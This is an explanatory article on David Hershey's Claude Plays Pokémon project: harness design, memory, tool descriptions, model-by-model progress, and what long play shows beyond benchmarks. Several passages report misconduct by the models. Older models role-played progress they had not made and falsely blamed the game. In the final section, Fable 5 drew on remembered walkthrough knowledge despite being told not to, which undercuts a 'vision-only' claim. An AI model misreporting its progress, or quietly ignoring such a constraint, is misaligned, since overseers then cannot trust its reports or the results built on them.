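# David Hershey's interviews and talks on Claude Plays Pokémon and building agents

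## The project, its results and where Hershey has spoken about it

Claude Plays Pokémon is a Twitch livestream in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plays Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996. David Hershey, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, built it. The stream started in February 2025, the week Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after Hershey had run the same experiment inside the company for about eight months. In interviews and talks since then, he has used the game to explain how to build software in which a language model works by itself for hours, and how to tell whether that software works well.

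### Agents and the game

A language model takes in text (and, in Claude's case, images) and writes text in reply. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. The model cannot press a button on a Game Boy, so a programmer writes a program called a harness, which gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs the loop. A tool is a function that the model can have the harness run. When Claude makes a tool call to press A, the harness presses the button in an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy) and sends back a screenshot, and Claude chooses its next action.

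Models read and write in tokens, units of text or image data that are often shorter than a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take in at once, which was 200,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hershey told Demetrios Brinkmann in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) that three days into the stream, Claude had taken 16,884 actions. Each action returned roughly one screenshot, and that many screenshots do not fit in the context window. Claude therefore remembers most of its game only through the summaries and notes that it writes and that the harness gives back to it.

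Pokémon Red takes more patience than skill. The player starts in a house in Pallet Town, gets a first Pokémon from Professor Oak, and then walks through towns, forests and caves, catching more Pokémon and training them in fights. The fights are turn-based, so the game waits until the player picks a move. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, who are all in different towns. With all eight badges, the player can enter Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way forward. Beyond it is the final championship, against four expert trainers in a row and then the player's rival. An average person needs about 26 hours to finish the game, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay on the early public runs. For a language model, the fights are easier than what comes between them, such as finding the way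 out of a cave or remembering which floors of an office tower it has already searched.

### How the project began

Hershey spent most of his earlier career on machine learning infrastructure. At Anthropic he helps customers build agents, and in spring 2025 he was also leading a team that worked on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen data. In June 2024 some of his customers were building agents that impressed him, and he wanted somewhere to practise building his own. He thought he would go deeper into the work if he enjoyed it, so he looked for the most enjoyable agent project he could think of.

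Hershey told Brinkmann that someone else at Anthropic had already connected Claude to Pokémon as a small test, and that he took it from there. Ben Sherry, who interviewed him for Inc.'s *Anthropic’s Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), traces the idea further back, to a YouTube video about a model that learned the game through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, another inspiration was Twitch Plays Pokémon, the 2014 stream in which 1.16 million people controlled one game by typing button names into a chat box. These accounts are compatible, since the video probably prompted the colleague's test and the project's name evidently comes from the Twitch event.

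Besides being fun, Pokémon Red was a practical choice because it doesn't require fast reactions. Claude writes a paragraph of reasoning before it acts and sees nothing between screenshots. In an action game, the character would die while Claude was still writing, but Pokémon Red waits for input. Progress is also easy to measure because every player reaches the badges and other milestones in roughly the same order.

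For months, only colleagues followed the project. Hershey posted clips and updates to a Slack channel and joked that he was Claude's social media manager. Most of the company took no notice at first, but Dianne Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, told Inc. that more people joined each time Claude caught a Pokémon or won a battle. Hershey considered a public release in October 2024 but dropped the idea because the model available then would have given viewers about twelve hours of material before it stopped making progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them enough to watch. When Hershey learned that the Pokémon results would be part of the model's announcement, he and a small team hurriedly put the stream together. Staff had picked the rival's name, Waclaud, in a poll, and Hershey's team had written it into the instructions, but viewers were soon delighted because they thought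 Claude had chosen it.

### How far each model got

Hershey goes back to the game with each major new model, and the habit has left a record that now covers about two years.

| Model | Time of play | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | before February 2025 | Did not leave the starting house |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | from June 2024 | Left the house; accounts differ on the rest |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | from October 2024 | Got a first Pokémon and went a little further |
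| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | from February 2025 | Won three badges |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | May to November 2025 | No further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet |
| Opus 4.5 | from November 2025 | Won eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| Opus 4.6 | from February 2026 | Stuck in Victory Road, but got there much sooner |
| Opus 4.7 | to May 2026 | Finished Pokémon Red |
| Fable 5 | announced June 2026 | Finished Pokémon FireRed |

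The earliest rows are the least certain, though there is little dispute about Claude 3 Sonnet. It failed to leave the house, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), and Abram Brown of The Information reported that it could not get the game going. Hershey began working on the project only around the release of 3.5 Sonnet, so he presumably ran the older model for comparison.

Accounts of how far 3.5 Sonnet got differ. Hershey told Brinkmann that the original June model got out of the house and meandered, and that the October update then obtained a starter Pokémon. According to Sherry, the June model caught a Pokémon and left Pallet Town, and the October model got stuck in Viridian Forest. In Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, a machine-written summary of one of Hershey's talks, the June model barely manages to choose a starter and the October model reaches Viridian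 City, the next town. The conversation with Brinkmann deserves the most weight because it preserves Hershey's own words, though he was speaking loosely, and two runs of the same model can end in different places. The differences matter little, since in all three accounts the October model gets further than the June one and both stop early in the game.

The evidence for 3.7 Sonnet is firmer because the public could watch it play. Anthropic reported that the model won three badges in the company's own test, over tens of thousands of interactions. On the second run of the public stream, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave, which is three times as long as an average person needs for the entire game. Hershey told The Information in the stream's first week that he doubted 3.7 Sonnet would finish. He expected it to have particular trouble in the Safari Zone, a park that the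 player must cross in a limited number of steps. The model did not finish and never reached the Safari Zone, because it got stuck in the criminal hideout under Celadon City, the home of the fourth gym.

Four more models then failed to get past that part of the game, although they reached it faster. Opus 4.5 got past it at the end of 2025, and its run shows how unevenly the difficulty was spread. Viewers measured its progress in steps, each a round in which the model reasons and then acts. It took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office tower, and then some 50,000 more inside the building, largely because it ignored a key card lying on the floor. The Safari Zone, which Hershey had picked out as the great obstacle, took only about 8,000 steps, while a ruined mansion with switch-operated doors took 112,000. By the time Opus 4.5 was stuck among the boulders of Victory Road, it had taken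 around 230,000 steps.

Opus 4.6 covered the same ground in about 30,000 steps, then spent months in Victory Road because it could not reliably recognise the floor switches. Opus 4.7 could, and it won the championship in May 2026, which *On getting unstuck* also records. The step counts are only roughly comparable, because Hershey had changed the harness for this run. He added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing pictures, and he let the model send more button presses in a single step. Nobody has run the older models in the newer harness, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the model alone, though Opus 4.7 did see the switches without zooming in. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already finished Pokémon Blue, the twin version of the game, a year earlier, with a harness that gave it considerably more help.

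The last row concerns FireRed, a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red with better graphics and much the same story. On its launch page for Fable 5, Anthropic states that the model finished FireRed from raw screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or any game state (facts such as the character's location, which Hershey's harness reads from the emulator's memory). Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with such aids. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, by an outside developer, qingze, repeats the experiment and accepts the result as real. But qingze read the model's reasoning and doubts that vision explains the result, because some of what the model relied on never appeared on the screen. That is a fair objection to the phrase "vision alone", since every recent model has been trained on a great deal of internet text about Pokémon, and in a remake of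 the series' most famous game it is hard to tell what a model sees from what it remembers.

### Interviews and talks

Most of what Hershey has said in public about the project dates from the first three months of the stream.

- Late February 2025: The Information, a technology news site, ran Brown's interview with him and Penn about why Anthropic tests Claude on a game at all.
- The same week: he spoke to Sherry of Inc. about the project's origin and about what extended thinking, the ability to reason at length before acting, had changed.
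- 4 March 2025: the podcast Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* (2025) gave 38 minutes to the design of the harness.
- 20 March 2025: MLOps Community posted Brinkmann's conversation with him, which they had recorded in the stream's first days. It goes through the harness and then turns to fine-tuning, which Hershey advises most companies to put off.
- March 2025: he discussed Claude's failures with Ars Technica. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* later quoted his admission there that Claude was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all".
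- Spring 2025: he spoke at a hackathon on escaping from Mt. Moon, which Latent Space held with the cloud computing company Morph. Anthropic also released a video about the making of the project.
- April 2025: Engadget interviewed him about long tasks and about how little help he wants to give the model.
- May 2025: he talked to WIRED, and he gave a talk at Code w/ Claude, Anthropic's conference for developers.
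- 2 October 2025: Hayden Field, as guest host of the podcast Decoder, interviewed him for 47 minutes in The Verge's *The good, the bad, and the future of AI agents* (2025). Field introduced him as the leader of the applied AI team, and the subject was the new Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the work that companies give to agents.

These interviews and talks all predate Opus 4.5, so Hershey's descriptions of what Claude cannot do are about models that had not got past the middle of the game.

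Two of the conversations have full transcripts. MLOps Community publishes one, evidently produced by speech recognition software (Claude sometimes appears as "quad"), and Latent Space links to the other from its episode page. The hackathon talk is available as a video with a machine-written summary. The press interviews are available only as the quotes reporters chose.

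## How the harness works and how he says to design one

Hershey first tried other people's published designs, including Voyager, NVIDIA's 2023 Minecraft agent. He then wrote his own, and he told MLOps Community that he had since removed a lot of its complexity. He wrote it partly to learn. In graduate school he took a class in which Andrej Karpathy had students write gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) from scratch, and he credits that assignment with about 30% of his understanding of machine learning. However, Engadget reports that he left much of the programming for the Pokémon project to Anthropic's coding agent. Both accounts could be true if he learned more from reading Claude's output than from coding, and he does say that he came to know how Claude thinks by reading huge amounts of what it wrote as it played.

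### One turn of the game

In *Claude plays Pokemon*, his talk at Code w/ Claude in May 2025, Hershey explained how an agent plans, acts, learns from the result and starts again, using a scene from the start of the game in which Claude's character is standing in front of his mother. The harness sends Claude a prompt made up of the tool descriptions, the system prompt (instructions that stay the same from turn to turn), the knowledge base and the recent history of play. Claude writes some reasoning, decides to talk to her, and ends its reply with a tool call to press A. The harness presses the button and sends back a screenshot and the game state. If a dialogue box has opened, Claude can tell that the press worked.

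Claude keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the harness has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions each turn, as Lance Martin explains in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a post for which he thanks Hershey among others.

The line of the game state that gives the character's location matters a good deal, although Hershey called the game state "pretty minor" when he spoke to Brinkmann. In spring 2025 an anonymous experimenter ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on a simpler starter version of the harness that Hershey has published. According to the resulting *Research Notes*, models without that line would invent a location and act on it. Even with the line, they often argued that it must be wrong, and they stopped only when the system prompt sternly told them that the location came straight from the game's memory and that they had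 to trust it.

### The three tools

Claude uses the first tool to send a list of buttons, chosen from A, B, Start, Select and the four directions, and the harness presses them in order. This is the only control Claude needs in fights and menus.

Walking is harder because, to reach a door with the direction buttons, Claude has to find the door in the screenshot, find its own character, and count the steps between them. Hershey found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was poor at judging the distance to where it wanted to go, so he built Navigator. Claude names a spot on the current screen, and the harness walks the character there if it can be reached. Summify's summary of his hackathon talk compares this to giving Claude a touchscreen.

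Hershey told Brinkmann that Navigator was the only real simplification he made for Claude. That understates the role of the rest of the harness, because Navigator is of little use to a model that can't tell which spot is which. *Research Notes* reports that Claude almost never used the starter code's navigation tool when it was switched on. Writing grid coordinates on the screenshot helped, as did an overlay like the stream's, which colours blocked squares red and open ones cyan. But Claude still used the tool only occasionally, and the experimenter didn't consider the tool a big help. The stream used the overlay and Navigator together, so some of the credit Hershey gives Navigator probably belongs to the overlay.

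The third tool edits the knowledge base, and it makes up for Claude's lack of memory.

### What Claude remembers

Claude took 16,884 actions in the stream's first three days, or roughly one every 15 seconds. After every 30 actions, it wrote a summary of what it had done, and the harness replaced the full record with that summary. Hershey compares the way the history grows and shrinks to an accordion. Over the three days, Claude must have written about 560 summaries, one every seven or eight minutes.

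If Claude relied on summaries alone, each one would have to carry forward everything that mattered in the one before, and they would grow too long. Claude puts lasting facts, such as which types of attack work well against which Pokémon, in the knowledge base, where it can freely add and rewrite sections. Hershey told Brinkmann he was not sure this was the best way to manage memory.

The sizes come from Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-written summary of the Latent Space interview. It puts the system prompt at about 1,000 tokens, the knowledge base at no more than 8,000 and the whole prompt at up to about 100,000. It also gives the limit on history as 30 messages, whereas Hershey told Brinkmann 30 actions. The two limits differ if Claude's tool call and the harness's answer count as separate messages, and Hershey's own words are more reliable. The system prompt and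 knowledge base leave about 90,000 tokens for the history and tool descriptions, which allows up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning, screenshot and game state for each of the 30 actions.

The harness resends the history on every turn, so most of what Claude reads is text it has already seen. If the prompt grows evenly from about 10,000 tokens just after a summary to 100,000 just before the next, it averages 55,000, and 16,884 actions add up to more than 900 million tokens. Caching makes this affordable, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed and stored. The experimenter paid about $30 for 2,000 steps on the starter code. At that rate, the stream's first three days would have cost around $250.

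How well this system works depends on what Claude writes down. Martin compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon, in a setup where Claude keeps its notes as files in a folder. Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. It had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and had largely copied down what characters in the game told it. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as that the player can carry only 20 kinds of item and should throw some away before entering a dungeon.

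Opus 4.6 also saw the screen much better, so the three badges can't be credited to better notes alone. Martin has cleaner evidence from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, in which models also had to summarise their own past work. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84% with the same setup.

Some problems with notes are harder to fix. The experimenter observed that a model can't tell how long something took, so it often fails to record the solution to a puzzle that took it hours. It can also rely on a false note even when the screen contradicts it. In the trial, o3 noted the starter Pokémon's location wrong by a couple of squares, then searched the wrong part of Professor Oak's laboratory for hundreds of actions. The 2025 stream partly remedied such problems by having a second copy of Claude review the first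 one's notes and offer hints. The experimenter added a similar critic to the starter code and found that it helped more than it hurt, although it sometimes accepted the main model's mistakes and repeated them.

### How to design tools

Navigator is also Hershey's main example of how to design a tool. He told the audience at Code w/ Claude to watch the model work, note where it struggles, build a tool for that weakness, and write a description that tells the model when to use it. He had seen that Claude had no trouble pressing buttons in a fight but was bad at walking around the map, so he told it about this weakness and instructed it to use Navigator for moving around and press the buttons directly in a fight. Claude starts each game with no memory of the last one and has no other way to learn that it walks badly, though a developer might not think to tell it.

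An audience member asked whether simple tools, such as a button press, should sit on a separate level from more powerful ones, such as Navigator. Hershey thought clear boundaries mattered more. If two tools could both do a job, their descriptions should make clear which one to use, preferably with examples. Another person asked about hiding a long list of tools behind a single helper tool, which would find the right one after the model described what it needed. Hershey had not studied this with the new Claude 4 models, but his instinct was to show them the full list, because he trusts a smarter model with more of the context.

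Hershey said that Claude could handle 50 to 100 tools if they were well defined. He thinks the limit is mostly the person writing the descriptions, because the more tools there are, the harder it is to describe precisely how they differ. Once the tools overlap too much, he would start handing off larger pieces of work instead. A developer in the audience said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been less consistent with about 18 tools than with one. Hershey replied that the Claude 4 models follow precise instructions much better, but that vague or contradictory instructions can confuse them.

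Hershey leans towards putting advice about a tool in its description rather than in the system prompt, though he expects a strong prompt to work about equally well either way. Anthropic's software inserts tool descriptions into the system prompt, so the model receives both as text in the same place. But the description uses a format that Claude has seen in training, and it makes clear which tool the advice concerns.

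A year later, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic revisited several of these questions in the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), which draws on its coding agent, Claude Code. He agrees with Hershey that instructions for a tool belong in its description. But he now advises against examples, because they limit the newest models to the kinds of use they show. He would rather give the tool self-explanatory options. Claude Code also keeps some tool definitions out of the prompt until Claude searches for them, which goes against Hershey's instinct to show the full list. But Shihipar's reason is that unused definitions take up room, whereas Hershey was talking about whether the model would get confused.

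### Pressing buttons without looking

Claude often queues far too many button presses. Conversations in Pokémon come in short pieces, and the player presses A to read the next one. Claude plans to press A many times and stop when the conversation ends, as a person would. But the harness carries out the whole list before it takes the next screenshot, so Claude cannot stop partway. Hershey compares this to ordering 500 presses, closing your eyes and finding out afterwards what happened.

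Usually the extra presses start the same conversation again, which Hershey said happens "all the time". They can also do lasting damage. A Pokémon can know only four moves, so the player must choose one to forget before it can learn a fifth. Hershey saw Claude press through that choice and lose a move it needed. Summify's account of the hackathon talk describes a Pokémon that lost Tackle, its only attack, to Poison Powder and could no longer attack. To address this, Hershey added a line to the system prompt telling Claude that it will see nothing between the presses in a sequence.

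### Thinking between tool calls

Older models did most of their planning in their first message. Hershey describes the typical plan for Pokémon as entering the name Claude, giving the Pokémon nicknames and then winning the game. The plan failed at the name-entry screen, where the letters are in a grid and pressing left at the left edge moves the cursor to the right edge. When this happened, Claude would conclude that the game had a bug.

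The Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, could also reason at length between tool calls. Hershey showed what Opus 4 wrote when the same thing happened to it. After some initial confusion, it reviewed the letters the cursor had passed, worked out that the cursor had wrapped around, and continued entering the name. He chose this single example for a talk about the new models, and said only that Claude now catches such errors more often. He also said that, despite the added reasoning, Opus 4 would probably be stuck in Mt. Moon for about as long as its predecessor because it saw the game about as badly.

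The same models were also more likely to make parallel tool calls, meaning several calls in one reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always made one call and waited, so it needed two replies to talk to the character's mother and write down where she was. Opus 4 could do both in one reply, which avoids a wait and, near the end of a 30-action cycle, rereading almost 100,000 tokens. Hershey relaunched the stream from the stage with the new model and said he had seen it make parallel calls right at the start but not since.

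Parallel calls work well when neither depends on the other's result, as with a button press and a note. But if a model makes six parallel calls to press A, it can't see the result of one press before choosing the next, just as if it had sent one list of six presses. An audience member raised this problem and asked whether a model could plan too much, and Hershey said developers should deal with it in the prompt.

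### Does each new model need fewer instructions?

According to Summify, Hershey told Latent Space that he got better results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by removing the "band-aid" instructions he had added to steer earlier models around their mistakes. He had also grown less sure that he could tell a model how to be intelligent. In his talk three months later, he seemed more confident in guiding models with instructions, saying the Claude 4 models gave developers more room to improve results with precise tool descriptions.

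The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of instructions. A band-aid replaces the model's judgement with the developer's, so it becomes a burden once the model's judgement is better. The line about queued presses is information about how the harness works, which a smarter model still benefits from knowing.

Anthropic's later experience supports what he says about band-aids. Shihipar reports that his team removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for the newest models with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The team also replaced a rule to write no code comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. Martin says that in an agent for long tasks, Sonnet 4.5 used to finish early when it detected that its context window was nearly full, so the team had the harness clear the window. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the clearing became "dead weight".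 On the Pokémon stream, Hershey eventually removed the critic and several hints about what things on the screen look like.

Even so, he kept adding to the harness. Levine quotes the project's list of changes for Opus 4.5, most of which concern Navigator. Navigator gained support for Surf, the move that lets the player cross water, and stopped planning routes over floor tiles that spin or teleport the character, because Claude couldn't tell when a route crossed one. Neither change added instructions on how to think; the first was needed because Claude had finally got far enough to use Surf, and the second fixed a flaw in the tool.

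The zoom and screenshot-storage tools added with Opus 4.7 fit less easily into a pattern of steadily simplifying the harness. Opus 4.7 did not need to zoom in to see the floor switches in Victory Road, so the zoom tool seems to compensate for a weakness that only earlier models had. The stored screenshots helped at least once. Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City without recognising it, then later identified the building from a saved picture.

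The outside trial suggests that in spring 2025 it was too early to remove much from the harness. Some of the experimenter's additions helped. Claude almost found its way out of Viridian Forest after getting a tip to explore mazes by "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying another. But Claude mostly ignored coloured squares that marked where it had already been, and maps that the models drew in text characters probably did more harm than good.

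The best evidence for Hershey's claim is Fable 5's completion of FireRed without navigation aids or game state. Anthropic has not published the harness for that run, but Qingze Hu, a developer who repeated the experiment as far as the first badge, built one to match the description. According to Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, it has about 800 lines of code, a system prompt of about 350 words, and two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for writing notes. The prompt still contained one or two workarounds for model errors, including a warning not to treat the model's own notes as fact. Hu added it because a small model in an earlier run had written that no direction worked and then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns.

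Hu's FireRed harness kept two parts of Hershey's original design, the regular summaries and the notes. For a later game of Pokémon Sapphire, Hu cut the prompt further, removing the rule about notes and the advice on how many buttons to press at once. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model played faster than in FireRed, although 2,000 decisions cost $93.87, up from $73.50. Because the game also changed, this is only weak evidence that the cuts helped.

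## What hours of play show that standard tests miss

Hershey thinks that watching a model play for days tells him things about it that its test scores do not. He set out most of the argument when he spoke to MLOps Community:

1. Most tests give a model one prompt and mark its one answer.
2. An agent has to take in new information for hours and change course when something fails.
3. Ten hours of such work is hard to grade.
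4. A game makes grading easy, because a player either has the badge or does not.
5. Anthropic did not train Claude to play Pokémon, so its progress reflects more general abilities.

His examples of ordinary tests were MMLU and GPQA, both sets of multiple-choice exam questions. A model that gets a question wrong loses one mark and starts fresh on the next, whereas an agent that takes a wrong turn has to continue from wherever it ends up. Penn made a similar point when she told The Information that relying on such tests was like judging how smart someone is by an SAT score.

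Hershey's main evidence was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He said some of its benchmark scores looked much like its predecessor's, but the difference in Pokémon was "night and day". The improvement in Pokémon is clear from how much further 3.7 Sonnet got in the game, but the similarity in scores is hard to check because he did not name the benchmarks.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence a year later. It used 83 language models' scores on 49 standard benchmarks, which overlap so much that two numbers per model account for about 90% of the variation in scores. When 16 of those models played Pokémon battles against other models, the same approach accounted for only 27% of the variation in results. Several models with top scores on standard tests did badly in battles. This supports Hershey's view that standard scores leave something out, but it doesn't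 show that the missing part is the ability to work for hours, because a battle lasts only 20 to 100 turns. One of the existing benchmarks also ranked the models fairly similarly to the battles, with a correlation of 0.77.

### What Hershey saw

Claude's most obvious problem was misreading the screen and walking into walls. Landymore's *One of the World’s Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* quotes Hershey telling Ars Technica that he can easily see that a building is a building and that he can't walk through it, but that this is hard for Claude. Hershey suspected that Claude's training data contained few detailed descriptions of anything that looks like a Game Boy screen. He thought Claude would see better in a game with more realistic graphics, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can’t beat Pokémon*, which reprints part of the same interview.

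A test with one screenshot and one question could have revealed that much, but hours of play also show what Claude does after misreading something. Summify's account of the hackathon talk describes Claude pressing A for hours at a dialogue box that it only thought was there. Hershey told Engadget that 3.7 Sonnet would still make a guess and act on it for hours, but that earlier models "would kind of go on doing that forever". He told Inc. that his customers had complained about the same thing in their own agents, where earlier versions of Claude made a false assumption and then struggled to reverse course.

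When older models were stuck, they often declared that the game had a bug and asked for a reset. One Claude model wrote a formal letter requesting one, according to *On getting unstuck*. They also role-played progress they had not made. According to Summify, Hershey said the newer models had largely stopped asking for resets and kept trying instead. That may be true on average, but 3.7 Sonnet still blamed the game. Its second public run ended because it didn't realise it had to talk to a character called Bill to continue the story. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes it walking in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken, until Hershey's team abandoned the run at 35,000 actions.

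In the third run, Claude had been stuck in Mt. Moon for about a day when it made its own Pokémon faint on purpose. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the game returns the player to a Pokémon Center, so this got Claude out of the cave. Engadget lists the trick among Claude's more novel solutions. But the Pokémon Center was on the side of the mountain where Claude had come in. Claude concluded that it had crossed the cave, deleted all its notes on the route, and had to start again. Someone grading the idea by itself might have given it good marks for creativity, but the mistake that mattered came afterwards, when Claude did not check where it was.

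Later models made the same kinds of mistake less often, but they could still lose days to them. In *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Bradshaw (2025) recounts how Opus 4.5 spent about four days and 8,000 steps walking around the top of the fourth gym, looking for an opening. It had connected the move Cut with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof, but the entrance was behind a small tree it had walked past many times. It eventually gave up and moved on. When it came back over 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

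It is often hard to tell from such failures which ability is missing. Opus 4.6's failure to recognise the floor switches in Victory Road looked like a vision problem, but a viewer who commented on Bradshaw (2026), *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, remembers the model noticing the unusual tile, checking that it wasn't an item and dismissing it as decoration. If so, the main problem was reasoning, since an unusual tile is the obvious place to try pushing a boulder. The milestone shows only that the model stopped there, so someone has to read what it wrote to find out why.

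### The quest for Flash

Hershey's favourite example of improvement is how Opus 4 got Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. After the third badge, the next stretch of the game goes through Rock Tunnel, which is dark. A man in a building elsewhere gives Flash to players who have caught at least ten species of Pokémon. In *Claude plays Pokemon*, his talk at Code w/ Claude, Hershey said that the model found the man, learned the condition, and spent 24 hours catching Pokémon without getting distracted. It then went back for Flash and headed straight to Rock Tunnel. He called this by far the best planning he had seen from a model. WIRED's account of the same quest gives two days instead of 24 hours.

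Hershey put the quest at about 100 million tokens. Most of those were recent history that Claude reread on every turn, so it took in less than 100 million tokens of new information. Still, Claude had to keep its plan intact through dozens of summaries.

When Opus 4.7 made the same detour a year later, a viewer pointed out that Claude doesn't need Flash, because the stream's overlay marks the squares that the character can walk on, even in the dark. Opus 4 had carried out a long plan very well without working out that it could probably have skipped it. Hershey could see that it planned much better than the old model only because he watched it play. From badges alone, he would have concluded that the new model was no better.

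Hershey's remark about nicknames is weaker evidence. He told both Latent Space and the hackathon audience that Claude protects Pokémon more carefully and heals them sooner after nicknaming them. Summify's summaries include no counts and no comparison with runs without nicknames, so this is an anecdote. It would be easy to test by playing the same part of the game with and without nicknames.

### How much a badge tells you

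Hershey told Inc. that success is hard to define for most work, but that progress in a game is "often measurable and linear". But the measurement depends on what one counts. Anthropic's chart for 3.7 Sonnet plotted milestones against the number of actions, each with up to several paragraphs of reasoning. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* converts the roughly 35,000 actions on the chart into about 140 hours, compared with 26 hours for a person to finish the whole game. The stream's pace in its first three days gives a similar figure, about 150 hours.

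The human figure is less certain because it comes from a website where players report how long games took them, which leaves out many people who gave up. One commenter on the essay got stuck in the first room as a child, like Claude 3 Sonnet, because he didn't realise he had to stand on the mat and press down. But even if an average beginner needed twice as long as the website suggests, they would finish the game in about 50 hours, while Claude won only three badges in 140 hours.

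The number of actions is also a poor way to compare different systems. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game than Pokémon Blue, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 106,505 steps and 813 hours to finish Pokémon Blue. GPT-5.1 used about an eleventh of the steps but more than an eighth of the time, because its steps took longer on average.

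The other problem is the small number of runs. According to Summify's summary of the Latent Space interview, Hershey judges a model by which milestones it reaches over several runs, and he compares this to integration testing, in which programmers check that a whole system works together. He also said that extensive experiments can cost thousands of dollars. But a single run can be misleading. Karten and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play Pokémon Emerald several times with the same harness, only as far as the first gym leader, and its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes.

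Luck may also have helped Opus 4.7 finish Pokémon Red. Early in its run, it threw away the item that teaches Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave. Earlier Claude models often used Dig when they were confused, and lost their progress on the puzzle they were solving. Viewers disagree about whether having Dig would have stopped Opus 4.7 or only slowed it down. Runs vary so much that if one model reaches a badge twice as fast as another in a single run each, that doesn't show it is better. But four successive models failed to get past the same part of the game and the next one succeeded, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

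### Is it the model or the harness?

Gemini relied heavily on its harness in its 2025 win. The harness drew a map that filled in as the model explored, and the model had instructions to explore everything first. It could also put markers on the map and call a separate navigator that used a language model to plan routes. With this help, Gemini could skip much of the remembering and spatial reasoning that kept Claude stuck for months.

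Gemini's developer later removed much of this help, including the map and the specialised helpers, though Gemini could still write its own Python programs to find routes. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Gemini finished Blue again with this harness, which was roughly comparable to Claude's, about two months before Opus 4.7 finished Red. So Gemini was probably ahead of Claude at the game, but by less than the first result suggested.

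Hershey deals with the harness problem by giving Claude as little help as possible. He told Engadget that he could easily have programmed a route for Claude to follow, but that this would only have tested whether it could follow instructions, which he already knew it could. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (2026) calls his stream the best test of underlying progress because Claude gets so little help. But his harness, though small, has changed between models, which makes the models harder to compare. Comparing Claude with other companies' models is harder still, because the people who run the main Pokémon projects each get free tokens for only one company's models.

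Karten and colleagues built their contest to separate the effect of the model from that of its harness, by changing one while keeping the other the same. They describe each harness by five features: the information it gives the model about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it provides, and any fine-tuning. With their own harness, Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 2 hours 24 minutes to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for average human players. When the researchers put leading models into general coding harnesses, such as Claude Code, the models lost track of how far they had got. With no harness, they made almost no progress.

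The game in this contest kept running while the model was thinking, which put slow models at a disadvantage they would not have on Hershey's stream. The winning team avoided this problem by having a language model write scripts for parts of the route, then training small neural networks to copy and improve on them. They finished in about 40 minutes, but their method would not serve Hershey's purpose, because a system trained on the route shows little about how a general model copes with something new.

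The contest independently supports what Hershey saw on the stream. Models kept switching between goals, stuck to bad plans, or made more errors because of one in their memory. Karten and colleagues say that coding and mathematics benchmarks don't reveal these failures because their questions are independent.

### What Claude already knows

When Hershey says that Claude was not trained on Pokémon, he means that Anthropic did no special training for the game. He told Ars Technica that Claude does know, from what it has read, that there are eight badges and that Brock is the first gym leader. At Code w/ Claude, he added that he had not asked Anthropic's researchers to make Opus 4 better at reading Game Boy screens, since customers weren't asking for that. He was unsure whether Claude's knowledge of the game always helped, because it sometimes led to confident mistakes.

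Prior knowledge of the game has sometimes helped the models. Gemini got well past an early Claude model on its first run because it remembered that the way out of Cerulean City was behind a tree on the east side. Later Claude models remembered this too, along with the rough locations of some cave exits. Some of the progress from one model to the next may therefore come from better recall of walkthroughs.

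The clearest evidence is in the reasoning Fable 5 wrote during Hu's July 2026 run of FireRed, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Hu used a Chinese translation of the game and told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. But on turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City, 141 turns before the game gave it that item. It also wrote the English names of places and characters throughout, although the screen showed them in Chinese.

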